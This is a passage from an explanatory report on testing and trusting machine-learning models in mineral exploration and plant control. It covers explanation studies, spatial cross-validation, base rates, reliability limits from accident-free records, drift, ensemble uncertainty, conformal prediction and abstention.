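| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often, but there was no sign that they helped people reject wrong advice. The separate assessments made people worse at rejecting it when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. In those cases, people who saw the assessments rejected 25.0% of wrong advice, while people who did not see them rejected 37.5%. Seeing the assessments conflict made no difference. Geologists could make the same mistake by treating agreement between a magnetic layer and a chemical layer as confirmation when both scores come from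 one model.

Whether such a display helps depends on how often the AI is right. When the AI was right 75% of the time, the separate assessments raised people's accuracy by about two percentage points (0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1). If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right only 40% of the time, their accuracy would fall by about 1.7 points. A display that helped in a model's home district could therefore lower accuracy in a new district where the model is right less often.

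Some experiments are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of how people understand radiology reports, participants and the AI were both wrong on some tasks, but seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong answer led participants to the right one. The medical review also cites two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice. These results make sense if readers know enough to recognise a bad reason. In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars rejected more of the wrong advice. Fluent prose alone is not enough. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), giving people analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how they relied on the AI.

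No comparable experiment has tested geologists choosing drill targets, so it is uncertain how far these findings apply to them. They have much more expertise than the typical participant, but their theories are weaker, which may make a bad reason harder to spot.

### What attributions support in exploration

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Geochemical Anomaly Delineation in the Yuanbo Nang District* applies these methods to mineral exploration. The study fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to chemical data from a gold district in Gansu, China. The model related gold concentration to the concentrations of elements such as arsenic, antimony and mercury. The researchers then used SHAP and plots of how the prediction varies with each element to identify the most important elements and describe their relationships with gold.

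The attributions are evidence that the model relies on arsenic, antimony and mercury to predict gold. If the model also predicts well on held-back samples, they are evidence that these elements carry information about gold in this dataset. They do not show that an anomaly has ore beneath it or that the relationship holds in the next valley. Geologists have long used these elements as signs of gold, so the result is plausible but adds little to what they already believed. A top feature such as the assay date would have been more informative, because it would have revealed a flaw.

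Researchers often treat a model's agreement with known geology as a reason for confidence. *DEEP-SEAM* (Luo, Farahbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of rare-earth prospectivity, reports that its model's insights agree with independent geological evidence and that this strengthens confidence in the model's predictions. Such agreement does justify more confidence, but how much depends on how often a flawed model would also look plausible.

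Suppose a company puts the chance that its model relies on a hidden shortcut at 30%. A sound model would give plausible attributions 90% of the time. A model with a shortcut might do so 60% of the time, because companies sample most heavily where the geology already looks promising. After seeing plausible attributions, the company should lower the chance of a shortcut to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%.

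In the earlier comparison of two drilling models, the opaque one was the better choice only if the chance that it was flawed was below 25%, so the explanation would change the decision. But if a flawed model looked plausible 80% of the time, that chance would fall only to 28%, and the company should still prefer the interpretable model.

### Winning acceptance and finding errors

Mern's *AI-Enabled Mineral Exploration*, a paper from the exploration company Terra AI, proposes that experts who review a model's outputs should be able to tell whether meaningful relationships or spurious correlations drive them. This is stricter than requiring a plausible geological explanation for each prediction, because reviewers must also be able to recognise a bad model.

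Vendors have a different reason to explain their models. JPT's *AI Offers an Exploration Edge for Companies That Embrace the Technology* (2026) reports that James Brady of the oilfield-services company Baker Hughes told an industry conference in March 2026 that AI must be explainable at the proof-of-concept stage. Unless a vendor can tell customers why a method works, he said, they will dismiss its success as a one-off. Their doubt is reasonable, because a sound explanation of why a method worked is some evidence that it will work elsewhere, but an explanation that merely seems convincing would reassure them just as well.

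Acceptance matters because even an accurate model does no good if nobody uses it. Penny Stewart, who runs the mining-software company Petra Data Science, described a geologist who had such success with a model that he published papers on it. After he left, his more conservative successors stopped using it. Stewart said in Mining Monthly's *Beware the black box* that her company uses SHAP plots to show customers what drives a model's output. The plots can also correct users' assumptions. For example, engineers tend to expect hard rock to slow a crusher, but Stewart said softer rock can do so too.

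The same plot can also win acceptance for a bad model. Researchers who study prospectivity often present attribution as a remedy for distrust. *Considering mineralization local-global geological features* (Hao and Xiong, 2026), for example, states that opacity limits geologists' trust in deep learning. Higher trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 papers, reports that studies usually measure trust by asking people how they feel, but often measure reliance by what people do. A company that surveys its geologists after installing an explanation tool will learn whether they like it, but not whether they catch more errors.

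It could find out by adapting Adebayo's test to its own reviewers. Its developers would deliberately build some flawed models, such as one trained on shuffled labels and one that scores cells only by sampling density. They would then mix these models' predictions with the real model's and ask geologists who had not worked on any of the models which to reject. The geologists would see explanations for only half the cases. The share of flawed models they fail to reject would replace the guess of 60% or 80% in the calculation above. The model based on sampling density is the harder test, because its high scores would fall on ground that geologists already favor.

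## Testing a model when true outcomes are scarce

Developers usually test a model on labelled cells kept back from training (held-out testing). When labels are few, they use cross-validation. They divide the cells into, say, five groups and train the model five times, each time holding back a different group for testing. They then average the five scores.

The average is a good forecast only if the held-back cells differ from the training cells about as much as the company's future targets will. Exploration data rarely meet this condition.

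### Neighbouring samples

Rocks 100 metres apart tend to be alike, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose a road crosses alternating bands of granite and basalt, each a kilometre wide, and a geologist has taken a sample every 100 metres. If some samples are held back at random for testing, a program that gives each one the rock type of the nearest training sample will be right about 90% of the time, because it makes mistakes only at the edges of the bands. But it has learned no geology and would be useless in the next valley. According to *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), testing a model on a random split of such data gives results similar to testing it on its own training data.

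*Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* measures how much a random split inflates scores on 9,473 drill-hole samples from South Australia. The models assigned each sample to one of six rock classes using the amounts of nine elements in it. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the share correct in each class averaged over the classes, so guessing scores about 17%. A simple neural network scored 62.0% with a random split, but 39.8% when the researchers grouped the sites into geographic blocks and held back whole blocks for testing. About half of its apparent advantage over guessing came from training on samples close to the test samples.

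The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a model. The network that scored lowest on the random split (59.6%) scored highest on the geographic blocks (43.1%). The differences between models are small, though, and the task was to recognise rock types, which are far more common than deposits. How much random splits inflate scores also varies between datasets. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a study in which random cross-validation was up to 40% more optimistic than spatial cross-validation.

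Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017) warn in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* that overestimating a model's performance can lead to accidents and higher costs. They propose keeping a minimum distance between training and test samples. If that distance is two kilometres, developers drop every training sample within two kilometres of a test sample before they train the model.

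Too much separation between training and test data makes a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) notes that spatial tests can under-report performance, especially when the model will only have to fill gaps between existing samples. A held-back block may also contain little variety, such as only one rock type. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) finds in simulations that spatial cross-validation severely overestimates a map's error when the training points are scattered at random over the whole area.

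That paper calls for tests that match the area where people will use the predictions. A company can start by measuring the distance from each planned hole to the nearest training sample. If samples lie 200 metres apart and the company plans to drill between them, a random split is about right. If the planned holes are five kilometres away, the test samples should also be about five kilometres from the training samples. The company should also compare the measurements at the planned holes with those in the training data, because distance alone doesn't show whether the rock is similar.

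Distance is only a rough guide, because the relation between measurements and ore can change from place to place. The review by Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues lists this among the field's main difficulties, since standard machine learning assumes all cases come from one distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *MineTRACE*'s poor results for copper and manganese in the north of Western Australia are an example. A company can test for this only between areas where it already has labels, and must then hope that the new area differs from those areas no more than they differ from each other.

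### Ground that nobody has drilled

Even a well-separated test needs correct labels, but ground labelled "barren" may be untested. Eliasof and Haber (2026) note in *GeoCFM* that it may also hold minerals that are uneconomic under current conditions. Such data are called positive-unlabelled because they contain some confirmed positives and a large remainder that mixes positives with negatives.

Treating every site without a known deposit as barren distorts the test as well as the model. Suppose two models each find both known deposits in a district and flag ten other sites. The first model's ten are all barren, but three of the second model's ten hold undiscovered deposits. The second model is more useful to the company, but the test gives both the same score because it counts flagged sites with undiscovered deposits as false alarms.

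Statistical methods for positive-unlabelled data try to estimate how many positives the unlabelled data contains. Many assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Eliasof and Haber call exploration an extreme violation of this assumption, because companies choose where to look.

Their own model uses no negative examples. It learns the spatial distribution of known mineral occurrences from maps of magnetism, gravity and other properties, then generates likely locations for new ones. They tested it on large rectangular tiles held out from United States government data. On these tiles, 25% of the known occurrences fell in the 5% of the map that the model ranked highest. The figure was 13% for the best conventional method and about 5% for a uniform spread of points. This score counts only occurrences that people have found, so it doesn't measure how well the model would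 do on the kinds of deposit they have missed.

A company's own barren holes are better negative examples than untested ground, but a hole can appear barren because it was too shallow. Some earlier holes at Mingomba stopped short of the target depth, and a developer who labeled them barren would have trained a model to avoid a high-grade deposit.

### Drill cores and surveys at different scales

The measurements can mislead a test as well. Caers lists four common errors in preparing exploration data:

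- averaging drill-core measurements up to the scale of a geophysical survey
- filling the gaps between measurements with a single smooth interpolation
- merging data from different zones without a geological reason
- applying a model from one area to another without testing whether it is valid there

All four, he argues, increase false positives and give AI a bad name for mistakes that people made in preparing the data.

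One of his examples concerns heavy rare-earth elements. The drill-core samples were 15 centimetres long, while the aircraft that measured radioactivity flew along lines 100 metres apart. The smooth interpolation between the lines had only about half the variance of the measurements. Developers often also average the core samples, or even move them, to compare them with the survey. Both steps remove local variation and make the survey seem more closely related to the metal than it is.

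Suppose a survey measures the broad variation in copper grade perfectly but misses the fine variation from one piece of core to the next, which has three times the variance. The correlation between the survey and a single piece of core is then 0.5. If the developers average 12 pieces from one hole, and the fine variations are independent, the correlation rises to 0.89. That figure is correct for the average of the 12 pieces, but it is misleading if the developers treat the average as the grade of a map cell 100 metres wide, because one narrow hole samples only a tiny part of the cell.

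Merging zones can create a correlation that is no use for choosing where to drill. Suppose one of two zones has high arsenic throughout because of its rock type, and also holds most of the gold. A model trained on both zones will learn that arsenic indicates gold, and will rate the whole of that zone highly.

Geographically separate tests can expose the last of Caers's errors and sometimes the merging of zones. They will usually miss the first two errors, because the developers smoothed the test data the same way as the training data. Caers's remedy for smoothing is to generate many possible interpolations that all match the measurements and vary as much as real data do. If a model's targets change from one interpolation to the next, the model is relying on detail that nobody has measured.

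### When deposits are rare

Suppose a company has tested its model properly and found that it flags 90% of real deposits (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of barren sites (its specificity). It applies the model to 1,000 sites, five of which hold a deposit. The base rate, the share of all sites that hold one, is therefore 0.5%. On average, the results will be:

| | Flagged | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
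| Deposit | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Barren | 99.5 | 895.5 | 995 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

Only 4.5 of the 104 flagged sites, or 4.3%, contain deposits. Barren sites are so common that the 10% the model wrongly flags far outnumber the deposits. For half of the flagged sites to contain deposits, the model would have to reject about 99.5% of barren sites.

The model is still valuable, because its 4.3% success rate is almost nine times the 0.5% expected from choosing sites at random. At the earlier figures of $1 million a hole and $50 million a discovery, that rate gives an expected profit of about $1.2 million a hole. But if a random split had inflated the measured specificity and the true value were 75%, the model would flag about 253 sites, of which 1.8% would be real, and each hole would lose about $0.1 million on average.

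Test sets can hide this problem because they usually contain a much larger share of deposits than the ground does. On *MineTRACE*'s test sets of 30 deposits and 200 background sites, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 27 deposits and 20 background sites, so 57% of the sites it flagged would be deposits. That share falls when deposits are rarer, but the model's error rates and AUC would not show by how much. For the same reason, a company's published success rate is hard to interpret unless readers know how common deposits were where it drilled.

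The error rates are uncertain. If the developers held back ten deposits and the model found nine, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Drilling tests the model directly but slowly. If drilling succeeds at 4.3% of the sites the model selects, the chance that 20 holes in a row find nothing is about 41%. If sites are chosen at random, it is about 90%. Twenty barren holes are therefore only about twice as likely with a useless model as with a good one. At the 4.3% success rate, the company would have to drill 68 holes, for $68 million, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Drilling the rejected sites would provide even less information, because all 896 together are expected to contain only half a deposit.

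### The rule of three

The calculation behind the 68 holes also shows how long a plant must run a controller to learn whether it is safe. Let *p* be the chance of an accident on any one day. If the days are independent and the chance stays the same, the probability of *n* days without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest accident rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

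(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. If a plant has run for 300 days without an accident, its operators can rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above one accident in 100 days.

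A control model that saves $10,000 a day but could cause a $100 million accident breaks even at one additional accident in 10,000 days. After *n* days without an accident, the operator can be 95% confident that the accident rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per day. Showing that the rate is at or below the break-even level would therefore take 30,000 accident-free days, or 82 years, and the equipment would wear out before then.

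Even at 50% confidence, the operator would need about 19 years. Counting minutes instead of days does not shorten the test, because it multiplies the number of trials and divides the permitted accident rate per trial by the same factor. If one accident happens during the test, the time needed for 95% confidence rises to about 130 years. An operator with 100 plants could gather 30,000 days of operation in 300 days, provided the plants really are identical, but it would be running an unproven controller in all of them.

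The required testing time depends on the cost of the worst failure. If a failure of the same controller could do at most $100,000 of damage, the controller would break even at one failure every ten days, and 30 days of testing without a failure would be enough. Testing alone can therefore justify many industrial uses of an opaque model, but not those where a rare failure would be a disaster.

### What a clean record can prove

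Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before they used neural networks in plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

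Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer who starts with no information at all, the chance that a system runs for a further time *t* without failing, after running for a time *t*₀ without failing, is

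*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some time without an accident therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without one. After a one-year accident-free trial of the controller, the chance of 20 more years without an accident would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

Few engineers would accept such a low figure, because they know something about the controller before the trial. Suppose their knowledge is equivalent to 10,000 accident-free days. The same formula then puts the chance of 20 accident-free years at 58% before the trial and 59% after it, so nearly all of the confidence comes from what the engineers believed before the year of testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept strong prior beliefs only if those beliefs have a scientific basis.

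IEC 61508 is the international standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on the dependability engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. The limit still matters in practice. They note that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the requirement for the earlier Sizewell B reactor.

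### Ways to shorten the test

Simulation is the most obvious way to avoid waiting 82 years. If a simulated plant runs 1,000 times faster than the real one, it can complete 30,000 days in a month. Butler and Finelli show that testing time depends heavily on how often a system receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing their one-in-a-billion requirement takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. They add that few slow systems can be tested so quickly, partly because someone must determine whether each answer was correct. In exploration, a model can score a site in a fraction of a second, but checking the result may require drilling a hole for three months.

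Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the oracle, the procedure that decides if each simulated outcome was acceptable, is correct. A simulator that has no sticking valves cannot show what the controller does when a valve sticks. Eliasof and Haber's results suggest how much simulated and real performance can differ. In their artificial world, 72% of the deposits fell in the 5% of the map that the model ranked highest, compared with 25% of known occurrences on the real tiles. The simulated result would have been a poor forecast of the real one, though the two tasks differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to simulation.

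In shadow operation, the model receives live readings and engineers record what it would have done, while the existing controller continues to run the plant. This exposes the model to real sensor faults without putting anyone at risk. It works well for alarms and maintenance forecasts, because engineers can compare them with what happened, but it is less informative about control. If the model would have opened a valve and the existing controller left it shut, the next readings reflect the shut valve and don't show what opening it would have done. The test would also miss an error that builds up through an hour of small adjustments. For control, the test is therefore useful only if engineers can judge each proposed action without seeing its consequences.

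Shadow operation also takes as long as any other trial, though engineers can learn more from it in that time. If the plant has 50 upsets a year, they can check how the model would have responded to 150 upsets over three years. If every response would have been safe, the rule of three puts the rate of unsafe responses below 2% per upset. That limit is useful, but it still allows up to about one unsafe response a year.

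An exploration company can run a similar test at almost no cost by recording the model's score for every hole its geologists already plan to drill. Because the scores are recorded before drilling, nobody can improve them by adjusting the model after seeing the core. But the test covers only sites that geologists favour, so it provides little evidence about targets that only the model would choose.

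Stress tests concentrate on dangerous conditions. Suppose engineers believe that the controller can cause an accident only when a certain pump fails, which happens on one day in 100. If they simulate 300 such failures and the controller handles them all, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is 1% per pump failure, or one accident in 10,000 days. Establishing the same bound from ordinary operation would take about 82 years without an accident. However, the calculation assumes that every accident begins with that pump failure and that the simulated failures resemble real ones.

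Littlewood and Strigini doubt that engineers can usually assume that software will handle ordinary inputs because it has handled extreme ones. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal load, because steel responds continuously to load. Software may pass every extreme test and still fail on an unremarkable combination of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress tests mainly as a way of finding faults. A neural network's output often changes smoothly with its inputs, but small changes can still push it across a threshold. A plant engineer therefore has only slightly more reason to trust the comparison with a bridge than they would for other software.

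Evidence from earlier systems may supply the rest of the confidence. If a vendor's controllers have met their safety target in all *n* previous installations, and the operator knew nothing beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%. This figure assumes that the new plant is like the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. A vendor of neural networks may use the same architecture everywhere but train it on different data each time, in which case each plant in effect has a new program.

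Combining these kinds of evidence helps, although Littlewood and Strigini expect the improvement to be modest. Simulation, stress tests and the vendor's record may also all miss the same problem, such as a type of feed contamination that no earlier plant has had.

### When old tests go stale

Even a long, realistic test measures a model's performance only under the test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models. Conditions at a single site also change. This can cause drift, which is distribution shift that develops while a model is in use.

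In a plant, drift can affect the readings or what they mean. A temperature sensor may gradually come to read two degrees too high. Deposits may coat a heat exchanger, so the same valve setting removes less heat than it did in the training data. The model can also cause drift. If it saves energy by running the plant closer to the pressure limit, it takes the plant into conditions that the training data barely covered.

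The rule of three assumes a constant accident rate, so it doesn't hold when the rate drifts. Butler and Finelli observe that if the failure rate changes over time, testers need even more data, because they must estimate it separately for each period. Suppose a plant changes its feedstock or major equipment every two years. At most 730 days of its record then describe the present plant. Even if those days are free of accidents, they rule out only rates above about one accident in 243 days. Because each change restarts the count, running the plant longer never brings that limit close to one in 10,000.

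Retraining creates the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long period without failure. A model that its vendor retrains every month never has more than about 30 days of operation behind its current version. The operating record of earlier versions still counts as evidence if the new one behaves almost identically. Engineers can check this on recorded data, but only for conditions the plant has already operated in.

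Operators can watch for some kinds of drift without waiting for an accident by comparing current readings with the training data and checking sensors against a second instrument. These checks would catch a faulty thermometer or an unfamiliar feedstock. They could miss a fouled heat exchanger, because each reading may stay within its usual range while the relationship between readings changes. Engineers can detect that change only by comparing the model's predictions with what the plant does next.

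Exploration data also go out of date, though more slowly. Whether a site counts as a deposit depends on metal prices and mining costs, so ground that a company rejected as uneconomic decades ago may be worth mining now. Companies also tend to drill the most obvious targets first, so a model tested on known deposits may do worse on the buried ones that are left.

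## Whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

Out-of-date tests would matter less if a model could flag predictions that are likely to be wrong. Many models already return a probability, and a company can check whether these probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a model gives 200 cells a 5% chance of holding a deposit, about ten of them should hold one. But a calibrated model can still be useless. If 0.5% of a district's cells hold deposits, a model that gives every cell a 0.5% chance is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose where to drill. To decide which predictions to distrust, a company also needs to know where the uncertainty comes from.

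### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of copper to two cells, one in a densely drilled area and one far from any hole. In the drilled area, half of the cells with the same measurements turned out to hold copper, so drilling more holes there would leave the prediction at about 50%. Statisticians call this irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. The prediction for the remote cell is little more than a guess, and the same model might have predicted 10% or 90% if the drill results had been slightly different. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means more data could remove it.

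Uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. If the company adds a gravity survey, the model may be able to distinguish the copper-bearing cells in the drilled area from the barren ones. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as the data. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* points out that two algorithms trained on the same survey can be uncertain in different places.

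### Disagreement within an ensemble

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, on slightly different versions of the data. For example, developers with 150 drill samples draw 150 times from them at random with replacement, so some samples appear more than once and others not at all. They train one model on this set, then repeat the process for each of the others. The models should make similar predictions where there is enough data to determine the answer.

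Developers can measure the disagreement with entropy, which expresses in bits how uncertain a prediction is:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the probability of outcome *k*. A 50% chance of ore has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a 90% or 10% chance has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies.

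If one member gives a cell a 90% chance of ore and another gives it 10%, their average is 50% and their disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the average is the same, but the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A user who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart, although new data would probably help only in the first.

This measure is part of Bayesian model averaging. A credal measure keeps the range of the ensemble members' predictions instead of averaging them. The simplest credal measure is the width of that range, which is 0.8 when two members predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

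### Which measure works better

A company drills each hole only once, so nobody can observe how much a real model would have changed if the drill results had come out differently. *Credal Wrapper* therefore simulates worlds in which the true chance of ore at every point is known. Each world is a square map with smooth bumps that represent bodies of rock, and the simulated samples cluster around a few places, as real drill holes do.

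To find out how uncertain a model really was, the researchers kept the 150 sample locations fixed, drew new results for them 80 times and retrained the model each time. They recorded how much its predictions varied at 784 points on the map. They then calculated each measure of uncertainty from a single ensemble and compared its ranking of the points with their ranking by this variation, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They repeated this in 40 worlds and ran a similar test on 1,218 real drill-hole samples from South Australia.

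| Models in the ensemble | Simulated: credal width | Simulated: Bayesian | Real samples: credal width | Real samples: Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.261 | 0.441 | 0.409 |
| 5 | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.664 | 0.653 |
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 0.671 | 0.675 | 0.803 | 0.841 |
| 40 | 0.684 | 0.719 | 0.843 | 0.902 |

In the simulated worlds, the credal width was better by about 0.06 to 0.07 with five or fewer models. The difference was no longer statistically significant with ten models, and with forty the Bayesian measure did better. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that the width depends only on the two most extreme models. If two models predict 90% and 10%, adding three that predict 50% leaves the width at 0.8 but lowers the entropy measure from 0.53 to 0.21 bits.

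The reversal may not be general. With ensembles of small neural networks, the credal width stayed ahead even at forty members. The reference that the researchers compared both measures with also uses the entropy formula, which may favour the Bayesian measure in large ensembles.

The size of the ensemble mattered much more than the choice between these measures. Going from five models to forty raised the Bayesian correlation from 0.416 to 0.719 in the simulated worlds. A company that can train more models should therefore do that first. The credal measure's advantage did not grow when the researchers cut the data from 500 samples to 100, so having little drilling data is not in itself a reason to prefer the credal measure.

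Some uncertainty measures fail completely. One credal measure used in earlier work takes the difference between the highest and lowest entropy within the range of the members' predictions. For deposit-versus-barren predictions, its correlation with the true uncertainty was about zero, because the difference depends heavily on where the range lies. A range from 40% to 60% gives a difference of 0.03 bits, while an equally wide range from 10% to 30% gives 0.41 bits. A vendor who says that its model "reports its uncertainty" should be able to show which measure it uses and how well that measure works on two-class problems.

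### When every member makes the same mistake

Even a large ensemble gives no warning of an error that all its members share. In the example that *Credal Wrapper* uses, a survey has drilled an ore body but not the barren granite next to it, and every member wrongly extends the ore into the granite. If they all predict a 90% chance of ore there, the credal width and the entropy measure are both zero. An algorithm too smooth to represent a narrow vein causes the same problem, because every model it produces will smooth the vein away.

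The uncertainty in the granite is still epistemic, since a few drill holes there would correct the prediction. Disagreement between models captures only the error that varies from one training set to the next. In a simulated test with 300 samples, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their total reducible error was 0.76, so disagreement was usually a good guide. The errors the models shared were concentrated at the edges of densely drilled areas, where the models had to extrapolate. A company looking for an extension of a known deposit will often drill at those edges.

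An ensemble of different kinds of model may help, because they extrapolate differently, but they all still learn from the same drill holes. Comparing each cell's measurements with the training data would also flag the granite if it is less magnetic than any rock the company has drilled, but not if all its measurements resemble those of the drilled rock.

### Conformal prediction

Ensembles offer no guarantee about how often a prediction will be wrong. Conformal prediction does, and it works with any model, including an opaque one. To predict copper grades, developers would follow these steps:

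1. Train the model and hold back *n* labelled samples.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each held-back sample.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new location, report the model's prediction plus or minus *q*.

Suppose the developers hold back 99 samples and accept a miss rate of 10%. They use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 0.3 percentage points of copper and the model predicts 0.8% copper at a new location, they report a range of 0.5% to 1.1%.

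The range will contain the true grade at least 90% of the time if the new sample is exchangeable with the held-back ones, meaning that every order of the 100 samples is equally likely, as it would be if the developers had shuffled them. The error on the new sample is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how accurate it is, although an inaccurate model will produce a wide range.

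Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least nine held-back samples, and a rate of 1% requires 99. With fewer, the ranked list of errors is too short to reach the required position, so the range has to be infinite. The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of held-back samples, not for each set. With 19 samples and a target of 90%, about one set in 20 will produce ranges that contain the true grade less than 77% of the time.

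A guarantee for all cells together can also hide poor results in the cells that matter. In the earlier example of 900 cells near mines and 100 under thick cover, the ranges could contain the true grade for 95% of the cells near mines but only 45% of those under cover, and still be right for 90% of all cells.

The problem is worse for rare deposits. When a model predicts categories, conformal prediction returns "deposit", "barren" or both as possible answers. If only 0.5% of cells hold deposits, a program that always answers "barren" is right 99.5% of the time but never finds a deposit. Developers can fix this by setting separate cutoffs for deposits and barren cells, but a 90% guarantee for deposits then requires at least nine known deposits held back from training, which many projects do not have.

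Exchangeability may not hold on new ground. Suppose 60 of the 99 held-back errors were below 0.15 points, and the model's errors double in a new district. The range of plus or minus 0.3 will then contain the true grade only about 60% of the time, although the software will still report 90%. Holding back whole geographic blocks, as in spatial validation, makes the errors more realistic but does not restore the guarantee. Giving more weight to held-back samples that resemble the new ground can help, but only if the company has such samples and knows which differences matter.

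Engineers at a plant will notice within a month if a forecast range that should contain the next day's temperature 90% of the time contains it only 75% of the time, and they can then widen the range. An exploration company that drills four holes a year would need many years to detect the same shortfall.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Once a model has a usable measure of uncertainty, developers can let it abstain, withholding a prediction and passing the case to a person. Suppose a maintenance model makes 1,000 forecasts, of which 50 are wrong. If it instead passes the 200 most uncertain cases to engineers, and these include 40 of the 50 errors, its error rate falls from 5% on all 1,000 cases to 1.25% on the remaining 800.

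Whether the plant benefits depends on how well the engineers handle the hard cases. If they get 10% of the 200 wrong, there will be 30 errors in total instead of 50. But if they get 25% wrong, there will be 60, and the plant would have done better to follow the model in every case. If the developer reports only the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps, abstention will look useful either way.

The cutoff should depend on the cost of a mistake. Let *m* be the model's chance of being wrong on a case, *h* the engineer's chance of being wrong, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. The model should pass the case to the engineer when

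(*m* − *h*)*L* > *c*.

If a review costs $500 and engineers are wrong 5% of the time, a forecast for a pump whose failure would cost $100,000 should go to an engineer when the model's chance of error is above 5.5%. For a fan whose failure would cost $2,000, the cutoff is 30%.

Abstention does not catch errors that a model makes with confidence. The ten errors left among the 800 forecasts will probably get no review. If an ensemble's members all extend ore into the barren granite, the model will not pass those cells to a geologist either. Abstention is also difficult in a controller that must act within seconds, because an engineer has no time to take over. The controller needs a safe fallback, such as a simpler controller.

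When a model abstains on a cell of a prospectivity map, the map should leave the cell blank rather than mark it as barren. Referring the cell to a geologist may not help much, because the geologist often has no more information about it than the model had. Taking another measurement may be more useful.

### Choosing the next hole

A company can use uncertainty to decide where to take that measurement. Suppose its geologists think the ore is equally likely to follow a fault or a layer of shale. At one possible drill site, the chance of hitting ore is 90% if the ore follows the fault and 10% if it follows the shale. If the hole hits ore, the probability that the ore follows the fault rises from 50% to 90%, and if it misses, the probability falls to 10%. Either way, their uncertainty, measured as entropy, drops from 1 bit to 0.47.

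The reduction is 0.53 bits, the same as the disagreement between the two models that predicted 90% and 10%. The entropy measure of disagreement is the average amount by which a result would reduce uncertainty about which member is right. If both hypotheses gave a 90% chance of ore at another site, a hole there would probably hit ore but leave the geologists just as unsure which hypothesis is true.

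Caers recommends comparing possible measurements by their efficacy of information, which is the average amount by which new data would reduce uncertainty about a chosen quantity. The calculation compares what the company believes now with what it would believe after each possible result. In the example, the chosen quantity is which hypothesis is true, and the efficacy is 0.53 bits at one site and zero at the other. The quantity could also be the depth or volume of the ore. Caers would drill first to eliminate hypotheses, then to estimate volume, and finally to estimate grade.

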